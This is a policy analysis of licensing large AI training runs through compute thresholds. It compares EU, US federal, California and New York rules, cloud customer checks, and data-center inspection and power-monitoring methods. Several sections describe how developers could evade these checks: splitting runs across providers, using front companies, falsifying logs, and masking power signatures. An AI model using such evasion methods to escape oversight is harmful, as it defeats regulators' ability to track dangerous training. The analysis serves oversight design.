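| Training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training a parent model, from which the new model learns to copy answers | No |

The guidelines don't explicitly mention failed runs. The exclusion for experiments seems to cover a run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch, since none of the abandoned weights end up in the final model. If the developer restarts from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts. Suppose the example buyer gave up after 25 days, started again from scratch and succeeded in 30. It would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model's total would be 9 × 10^25. Under the American draft, the buyer would still have had to report the first attempt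 if it had planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning is harder to measure than the main run. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts at each task, often on different machines from those that update the weights. The guidelines count computation that directly changes the weights, and their treatment of discarded synthetic data suggests that failed attempts should count too. A developer would need records from both sets of machines to calculate the total.

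The parent-model exclusion leaves the largest gap. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private and use it to train a smaller one. The smaller model's total would include the computation used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the computation used to train the parent, so it could stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would learn of the parent only if the parent counted as being on the market.

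A company that modifies someone else's model normally has no duty to notify, but it takes on the developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, that threshold is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 days on the whole example cluster. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough.

The American draft was less clear about how to calculate the total. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but it set the threshold for "any AI model training run" without stating whether a developer should add the stages together. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the stages were added together. California's threshold includes fine-tuning,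 according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier requirements apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The example buyer might not qualify as large if it has little revenue yet, like the startups exempt from the January duty.

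SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce training runs. They must report critical safety incidents, such as a major cyberattack or the loss of control of a model, to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A California Senate press release contrasts the EU's private filings with California's, which are less detailed but public. Journalists and researchers can read a published framework, but officials learn little from it about upcoming training runs.

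Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

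Developers will have to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The "system card" many AI companies already publish with new models can serve as this report. New York differs from California mainly in how it administers its law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive companies' reports and can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state attorney general will also enforce parts of the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover would be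 $300 million.

### When each government would hear of the run

Suppose the example buyer approves its plans on November 2, 2026, starts training on March 1, 2027, and releases the model in the EU and the United States on September 1. The table shows when officials would first hear of the run. It treats the American draft as if BIS had finished it.

| System | First notice of this run | Recipient | Approval needed? |
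|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By November 16, 2026 | European Commission | No |
| American draft | By January 15, 2027 | BIS | No |
| California's SB 53 | With the transparency report, by September 1, 2027 | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | With the transparency report, by September 1, 2027 | The public | No |

The European notice would arrive three and a half months before training starts, early enough for an official to ask questions. Under the two state laws, officials would get no warning, and the model would have been finished for three months by the time anyone read the transparency report.

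To turn the American draft into a licence, a government would have to add an approval decision and change the timetable. If BIS sent its questions on January 15, the answers would be due 30 days later. One incomplete answer would add 14 days and one round of clarification another seven, so the file could be complete on March 7. The example run would already have been going for a week, even if BIS took no time to read the answers. A licensing office would need the application several months before the start, or the power to make the developer wait.

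### Capable models below the threshold

Critics of compute thresholds object that a model's ability depends on much more than its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe other sources of improvement. A model can use more computing power when it answers a question, other companies can build software around it, such as tools or teams of cooperating agents, and some users can connect it to restricted data or equipment that its developer never had.

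Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters that performed as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers changed how it combined its attempts at an answer. Training a model of this size on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for two of the small models in the Commission's guidelines, would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American ones. Goemans and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

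There is stronger evidence that small models catch up with large ones than that they lead. OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, and much more capable models have followed it. A threshold may therefore still identify the developers that reach a dangerous ability first, even though it misses those that reach it with less compute a year or two later. That would give officials some time to prepare, but it wouldn't help them control the later models. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want governments to keep rules for large models and add rules for the companies, the systems built on the models, and the cloud services that run them.

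A compute threshold is also more practical than a test of ability because a developer can calculate a run's planned FLOP before training begins, but can at best forecast the model's abilities. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy", and under the AI Act it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

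California has no such backup. According to a California Legislature analysis of late changes to SB 53, lawmakers excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state agency will recommend changes to the legislature each year. BIS had planned to update its thresholds as technology advanced, and to cover models trained mainly on biological sequences in a separate survey with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

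The European threshold has the opposite problem, because it now covers a growing number of ordinary models. At 35% utilisation, a developer could pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about 3,700 H200s, or $111 million worth of chips. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that companies would probably release tens of models above the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. The Commission did include a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

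Lowering the threshold to include small but capable models would multiply the number of reports. At 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to file a report after a 90-day run on about 370 H200s. Those chips cost $11 million to buy, and many universities and mid-sized companies could rent them. Even that threshold would miss the 4-billion-parameter model.

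## Making cloud providers check their customers

A reporting duty works only if developers report, and a developer that expects to be refused a licence has a reason not to. If the developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs, officials can also ask the cloud provider. Apart from the developer, only the provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, and it keeps careful count because it charges for them.

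Google, Meta and SpaceX train on their own machines, so customer checks would not reveal their runs.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States drafted a rule on customer checks eight months before it drafted one requiring quarterly reports from developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied these checks to American companies that rent out servers, storage or networks where customers run their own software. The idea came from an order against foreign hackers that President Trump signed in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added training runs. Because hackers need only small servers, the proposal covered cheap virtual servers and proxy services as well as large clusters.

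Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. It would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account. It would have used these details to tell American customers from foreign ones, and verified only the foreign ones. It could have chosen its own methods of verification, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would also have had to state when the provider would refuse, monitor or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify.

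The provider also had to identify a customer's owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Suppose the example buyer is a French company in which two founders hold 30% each and eight investors hold 5% each. The provider would verify the founders. If five partners held 20% each instead, none would meet the 25% test, and the provider would have to judge whether any of them had substantial control. BIS asked for public comment on what "substantial control" should mean.

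The provider would keep its verification records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. Every year it would certify to the Commerce Department that it had reviewed and updated its programme. It would also report in the certificate how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how it had resolved each case.

Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on, needed their own programmes. The American provider had to send BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that a reseller was not running one, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

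The duty closest to a training licence would have required providers to report whenever a foreign customer used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models later by technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. A provider would have broken the rule by failing to report a run it knew about or should have known about, and deliberately avoiding the facts would have counted as knowing. An intentional violation could have been a crime.

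The report would have given the customer's contact and payment details, its training and cybersecurity practices, the estimated number of operations in the run, and the run's expected start and completion dates. A licensing office could have used it to find a foreign developer with no licence, or one that had a licence for 10^26 FLOP and planned to use three times as much. But the number of operations was only an estimate, and the provider would probably have had to get it from the customer. The provider would not have reported American customers, who would have reported their own runs under the other 2024 draft.

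BIS accepted comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The training reports and the duties on resellers were based on Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, which that revocation did not cover, so the government could still finalize them.

### Counting a customer's computation

To check the estimated size of a run, officials would need the provider to do some accounting. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure that they call a compute provisioning audit. They have in mind a possible export condition that would limit how much computing foreign providers could sell to customers outside the United States, but a licensing office could use the same steps:

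1. The provider gathers its allocation logs, which record the chips it assigned to each customer and when, along with its billing records. It adds readings of utilisation or electricity use if it has them.
2. It calculates a FLOP total for each customer, with the same hardware formula that the European Commission accepts from developers.
3. It adds up all the customer's jobs and compares them with the accelerator-hours it billed.
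4. Twice a year it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

Over 90 days the example cluster would use 216 million accelerator-hours. If the bills showed that figure but the job records added up to only 200 million, the auditor would ask about the other 16 million. At 35% utilisation, those hours would supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. The gap might be innocent, because customers often pay for reserved chips that sit idle. Bills are still a good check on the logs, since customers will object to being billed for extra hours and the provider loses money if it undercounts.

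Utilisation is harder to establish. A provider that rents out whole machines may have no software running on them, and the readings it does have can be misleading. One common reading, the share of time a chip is doing anything, can be close to 100% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its rated speed. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers assume a default utilisation or estimate it from power consumption.

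To check a customer against a threshold, though, a provider could ignore utilisation and calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation. An H200 running at its full 8-bit speed would perform about 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 14 million H200-hours. A provider could use its bills alone to clear every customer below that figure. The example cluster would reach 14 million hours on its sixth day.

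Reports twice a year are too slow for a licensing office. A developer could start the example run in January and finish it in March, and the provider's report for that half-year would arrive in July. A licensing law could instead require a warning each time a customer's total passed a set fraction of the threshold. For the example cluster and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the warnings would come at these times:

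| Share of threshold | Days of running, 16-bit | Days of running, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 |
| 75% | 25 | 13 |
| 100% | 33 | 17 |

The provider usually won't know the number format, so it should assume 8-bit and accept some early warnings. Even then, officials would have less than two weeks between the first warning and the threshold.

The reservation contract would give officials more time. Customers renting 100,000 accelerators reserve them in advance, and a 90-day reservation for that many comes to about 15 times the 14 million hours. The law could bar a provider from handing over chips under a contract that large until the customer showed a training licence or signed a statement that it planned no run above the threshold. Officials could then compare the signed statement with the later totals.

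### Training a model or running one

A provider can do all of this without reading the customer's code or data. Its records show who paid, which chips the customer had, whether fast links joined them, and roughly how heavily they were used, but not what they were computing. At the same utilisation, a customer that used the example cluster only to answer users' questions or run a thousand small experiments would pass 10^26 FLOP at about the same time as one that trained a model. A customer's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of its largest run, and for a big AI company it may be far above the actual size.

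Usage patterns would help a cloud provider tell training from serving users. A large training run probably keeps thousands of linked chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while serving rises and falls with the time of day and sends a stream of answers out to the internet. But when a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning, the work looks a lot like serving. A developer could also run both kinds of work on one cluster, or add dummy work to smooth out the pattern.

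Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. An auditor would notice a small biology laboratory that rented an enormous cluster. They rate the check's effectiveness as low, because a capable adversary could set up a front company in a suitable business. The check would help even less with a company like OpenAI, whose business includes both training and serving models. To find out which a cluster was doing, officials would have to ask the developer for its records or get evidence from the machines themselves.

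### The rule of November 2026

Until November, American export controls mostly did not cover rented computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS held in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A data center in Malaysia could legally rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

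On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to regulate remote access to chips more like physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. Sellers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

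"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 has 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them, less than 1% of the example cluster, exceed the threshold. At 35% utilisation, those chips would need about 440 days to reach even 10^25 FLOP. BIS set the threshold far below what a licensing office for frontier models would choose because it is trying to keep these companies from using large amounts of American computing at all.

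The limit's unit matters more to a licensing office than its level. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much capacity a customer has at one moment, so a provider can apply the test using only its allocation list and the chips' data sheets, without estimating utilisation or keeping a running total. But a customer just under the limit can train for as long as it likes.

The threshold also applies across "linked" data centers, which share work and data over a network as a single system, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing Chinese customers' chips between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping those customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

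The rule requires data centers, as well as chip exporters, to check who owns their customers. The checks must cover what CyberScoop quotes from the rule as "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries. This wording has no 25% floor like the one in the 2024 proposal. The licence requirement depends on headquarters, so a small Chinese shareholding would be a reason to ask questions but would not trigger the requirement by itself.

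The checks have to continue after the sale because the rule also covers later changes of use. A data center that bought its chips for local customers and then rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies could need a licence, even if someone else had originally imported the chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. A data center that relied on this exception would presumably have to know what its customer was running, which allocation lists don't show.

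The 2024 proposal applied to American providers but expressly excluded their foreign subsidiaries. The November rule applies to the chips themselves, including those in foreign data centers, regardless of who owns the data centers. Neither would have given officials information about an American developer training in an American data center, which is the most common case for a frontier model.

### Objections from the industry

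Cloud companies and others raised most of their objections in 2021, when the Commerce Department first asked how it should identify foreign customers and received 21 comments. Some feared a conflict with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its 2024 proposal that the information it wanted was either unprotected or exempt. The Bureau also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, and its proposed rule would have limited access to the records to people who needed them.

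The reply seems incomplete for Europe. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal duty, but only if the duty comes from the law of the EU or a member state. A provider following an American rule would need another legal ground. Customers in the United States would also lose some privacy, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has collected details from all of them. These problems matter much less for a training licence, because a law that covered only customers with thousands of accelerators would reach a few hundred companies at most, and hardly any private individuals.

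Commenters also expected substantial costs, which the government later estimated at up to about $170 million a year. BIS replied that providers could fit their programmes to their size and risks, that small American resellers could adopt their supplier's programme, and that providers with good security practices could apply for an exemption. A licensing law could go further and exempt most small providers. A provider would need about 4,600 H200s, running at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, to host a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. The law could therefore exempt any provider with fewer, at least for runs that stay with one provider.

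The objection about foreign competition is more serious. Commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers based elsewhere if they thought Washington might cut off their accounts. BIS promised to weigh any competitive disadvantage to American providers before cutting off an account. American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, which limits the threat at the frontier for now. But the 2024 proposal would have made leaving easy, because a customer could have signed with an American provider's foreign subsidiary. If the requirement is attached to the chips, as in the November rule, customers gain less by switching, as long as the best chips are American.

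Others doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers can get past identity verification. That is true of someone renting one server with a stolen card, but a customer that wants 100,000 accelerators can't be anonymous, because it has to negotiate a contract, arrange financing and pay hundreds of millions of dollars. It can still hide who controls it. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the cloud company whose missing GPUs Nvidia's staff tried to count. American policymakers are still examining whether a woman who reportedly helped arrange the deals has ties to the Chinese government.

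Software that searches company filings for hidden owners would help with such cases. Avellar and Grunewald warn that it is only as reliable as the records it searches, and that it screens customers before a sale but doesn't monitor them afterwards. They propose that accredited auditors review the checks, and that a government platform compare the reports with export licences and shipping records to find large customers for whom nobody has filed a report.

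### Customers with several providers

A developer can keep each provider's total low by using several providers in turn. The example buyer could train for 30 days with one provider, save the model, and continue with a second and then a third. Each provider would count about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26. Training one model on four companies' clusters at once would be much harder, because the links between them are slow.

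Warnings at 25% of the threshold would expose this, because all three providers would report the same customer. To stay below 25% with every provider, the buyer would need at least 11 of them. Someone would still have to combine the reports. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform on which providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Such a platform would need a common identifier for each customer that also covered its subsidiaries. Otherwise, a developer could rent under three company names. Providers would have to count FLOP in the same way and over the same period. They would also have to report customers well below the threshold, which would put more ordinary companies in the files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers and would not want to show one another their sales, so it would probably be better for each to report to a government office that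 added up the usage. That office would also need reports from providers abroad, and a developer trying to avoid a licence would have good reason to choose one that did not report.

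## Inspecting data centers

A licensing office gets most of its information about a training run from the company it regulates. Cloud providers' bills are a second source, but only for developers that rent their chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, American, European and British policies have all relied on self-reported computing figures, and no authority has set up an independent technical check. To check the figures, someone has to visit the machines or measure them from outside.

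### Choosing the sites

Inspectors first need a list of places where a large run could happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting by excluding as much hardware as possible because it could not support such a run. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could skip sites with fewer than about 4,600 H200s, which would need more than a year to reach it, unless fast links joined them to another site. A low threshold would make the list unmanageable. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the lowest threshold is 10^21 FLOP, which a single H200 could reach in about 17 days.

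Licence applications and providers' reports would supply the addresses of declared sites, but undeclared sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Servers for 4,600 H200s would draw only about 6 megawatts, so a developer could use them to pass 10^26 FLOP in a year at a site that satellites might miss.

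Sales records can be used to trace more AI chips than photographs can. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. The counts a tax office would collect for a chip levy could therefore help licensing inspectors find sites to visit.

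### From the paperwork to the final report

Avellar and Grunewald describe a four-stage visit for export officials to check whether chips are where they should be. The stages are a document review, an inventory check, evidence collection and a written report. A licensing office could follow the same stages and also ask what the chips computed.

Suppose inspectors visit the example cluster shortly after its 90-day run. Beforehand, the operator sends them a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will show them around. The licensing office would also want the filed FLOP estimate and the logs of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. On arrival, inspectors check their guides' identities. Avellar and Grunewald base this precaution on the alleged deception in the Super Micro case.

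The inspectors then choose a random sample of the 100,000 chips, read the serial numbers, examine the labels for tampering and test whether the machines work. Because an operator can forge labels, Avellar and Grunewald suggest also using the chips' built-in keys to identify them while they are running. Inspectors should also trace the network cables between the two halls, since slow links make a single training run across both unlikely.

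Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of servers. The cluster's 12,500 servers draw up to about 127 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might bring the site's total to 166. An inspector couldn't tell from the utility bill alone whether the extra power went to cooling and other equipment or to about 3,700 undeclared servers, so the inspector needs readings from the circuits that feed the racks.

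Next, the inspectors compare each part of the developer's FLOP estimate with records made for other purposes:

| Part of the estimate | Filed figure | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Serial-number sample, inventory, scheduler logs |
| Duration | 90 days | Scheduler logs, power readings, dates of saved model copies |
| Peak speed per chip | 990 trillion operations per second | Nvidia's data sheet, number format in the training code |
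| Utilisation | 35% | The chips' own performance counters, the model's size and number of training tokens |

The inspectors also have to account for everything else the cluster did. It had 216 million accelerator-hours available in the 90 days. Suppose the logs account for 205 million, including repairs and idle time. The missing 11 million are too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs at least 14 million. But at 35% utilisation they would be enough for an 8-bit run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. An office with the higher threshold could tolerate a gap of about 6% in one quarter, but it should add up the gaps across quarters.

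The operator controls the logs and could falsify them, so one remedy is to repeat part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data used in between, and inspectors rerun a randomly chosen stretch and compare the results. Repeating 0.1% of the example run would take 1,000 chips about nine days. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Koopmanschap and Barten found reruns in only three of the eight international proposals they compared.

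Inspectors can also gather evidence from staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among its six largely independent layers of verification. Inspectors could separately interview the engineers who schedule jobs, maintain the racks and lead training, and ask each of them which large jobs ran in a given month. Accomplices may lie convincingly in interviews, and the few people who know of a violation may stay loyal and not report it. But both methods could start with little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until further research is done.

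The final report lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and recommended follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald would attach photographs stamped with time and place and keep everything in a government database, which officials could consult when a licence came up for renewal.

### What inspectors may not copy

The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes in 16-bit format, so an inspector could copy them to a portable drive and leave with the product of a $3 billion cluster. Inspection rules should therefore bar inspectors from copying model weights, training data or code, and let the operator check photographs for details that would help a thief.

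The inspectors could take away counts, serial numbers, job times, power readings and hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. If someone later altered a file, its code would no longer match. Reruns could take place on a small cluster that both sides had inspected, so that only the result left the building.

An office that wants to know more than the size of a run needs more intrusive access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs for new methods and check logged data against research restrictions. The inspectors would learn some of the developer's most valuable ideas, which a licence based only on FLOP doesn't require.

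### Routine, random and challenge visits

Inspectors would agree routine visits with the operator in advance, perhaps one before a licensed run and one after it. These visits suit the slow work of counting and reconciling logs, but they give the operator time to prepare. A lottery would choose the site and date of random visits. One random visit a year would have about a one-in-four chance of falling within a given 90-day run. To have a 90% chance of arriving during the run, inspectors would have to visit about every 39 days on average. A visit after the run could still uncover it, but only from records the operator had had time to change.

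A challenge inspection responds to a specific suspicion, such as a tip from an engineer or a cloud provider's warning about a customer with no licence. The treaty banning chemical weapons provides a precedent. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections and seven include inspectors on site. Speed matters more here than in a search for smuggled chips, because an operator needs days to move 12,500 servers but only minutes to delete logs. Inspectors should therefore secure the records first.

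Operators could still deceive inspectors who visit at short notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's top level, which they judged not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits with destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception.

### Telling training from other work by its power draw

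A sealed meter could monitor a data center between visits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could reveal a training run at a site that claimed only to serve users.

Power draw in a large training run rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power. Serving users produces no such steady cycle, because requests constantly join and leave the queue. The timing of the training cycle also drifts, since each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes.

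The detector follows the rhythm as it drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how far each of 23 possible frequencies stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/36) × [sum of L − sum of frequency jumps]

L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strong the chosen frequency is compared with the typical frequency in the same frame. Each step to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the score. A real rhythm scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly, whereas a path through random noise has to keep jumping between frequencies. In one example, a site that was serving users scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

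Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 traces with a dominant training run and 200 with serving in its place, all with smaller training jobs in the background. They set the detector to raise false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows without the large run. It caught every large run when the rhythm drifted little or moderately, and 96% at the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

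These detection rates require a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record usage about every 15 minutes, would be too slow. The signal must also reach the meter without heavy distortion from the site's power equipment.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one flagged five-minute window isn't enough to justify a visit, because a day has 288 windows and an innocent site would set off nearly three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a running total of evidence, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole period. An office that restarted this test every day at 100 sites would expect one false alarm about every ten days, which inspectors could probably handle.

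An operator that knows how the detector works can weaken the signal. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so, and most failed. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest. In small experiments, this method needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model, which would stretch the example run from 90 days to about 174. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model would need a similar increase.

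All the power traces came from a computer model of a data center. Published measurements support the part that simulates training, but the researchers built the serving part themselves and had no real traces to check it against. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of requests, can also make power use rise and fall regularly. The method might therefore perform worse at a real site.

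The larger limitation for a licensing office is that the meter can indicate that a site is training a model but not how large the run is. A site permitted to train small models would trigger the same alarm as one hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP. The method suits sites whose operators declare that they do no training, where an alarm would be a good reason for a challenge visit.

Other researchers have proposed monitoring the network instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on a data center's link to the outside world that would record traffic for both sides to check later. The design is still schematic.

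### Checks built into the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table lists the ones most relevant to inspectors. The last column is a judgement based on the paper's descriptions.

| Mechanism | Readiness, April 2026 | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring | Usable now | No |
| Software that recognises training from cluster readings | Usable now if the operator cooperates | No |
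| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | No, a software update |
| Saving and rerunning parts of a run | Needs research | Probably not |
| Secure proof of what a whole cluster computed | Needs research | Probably |
| Tamper-resistant FLOP counter | Needs research | Yes |
| Chip that stops when its licence expires | Needs research | Yes |
| Run that starts only after several governments sign | Speculative | Probably |

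The software in the second row identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations. Engineers use those counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's built-in software, so they are good evidence only if the operator is honest.

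A counter that resists tampering would take leading chip firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, inspectors could start relying on it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The example cluster's H200s would never have one. Legislators have focused on the easier problem of verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

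### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare each plant's accounts with the material on site, install cameras, take environmental samples and study satellite images. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are expensive, countable and made by few suppliers, which would help inspectors track them.

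The most useful lesson probably comes from Iraq, where the IAEA missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its early inspections concentrated on checking facilities one by one. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country when planning its checks. A licensing office that inspected only the sites named in applications would make the same mistake.

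Inspecting a data center differs from inspecting a uranium plant in what inspectors can measure. They can weigh the uranium that remains in a plant, but a finished calculation leaves only records, which the operator keeps. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work on the same day, and the resulting model, unlike uranium, can be copied. Chips also emit no radiation that border inspectors could detect.

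The IAEA depends on the consent of governments, whereas a national licensing office could fine a company that turned inspectors away, or deny it its next licence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Who could enter a training site in December 2026

In December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain specifically gave officials the right to enter a data center to check a training run. Britain's approach is not set out in statute (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). The European Commission can demand information and access to a model, but the AI Act's rules on large models give it no right to enter premises. European product-safety officials can visit companies, and this power may extend to some AI systems, but it concerns products on the market.

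American export officials visit data centers to check where chips are. The 2024 reporting draft relied on the Defense Production Act, which also allows inspections of premises, but the draft called only for reports from companies. A prosecutor with evidence of a crime could seek a warrant to search a data center, but training a large model without permission is not a crime.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues goes furthest. It would require audits of models, security and management above a compute threshold, and let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development. The United States has so far chosen voluntary audits. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *AISN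 #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

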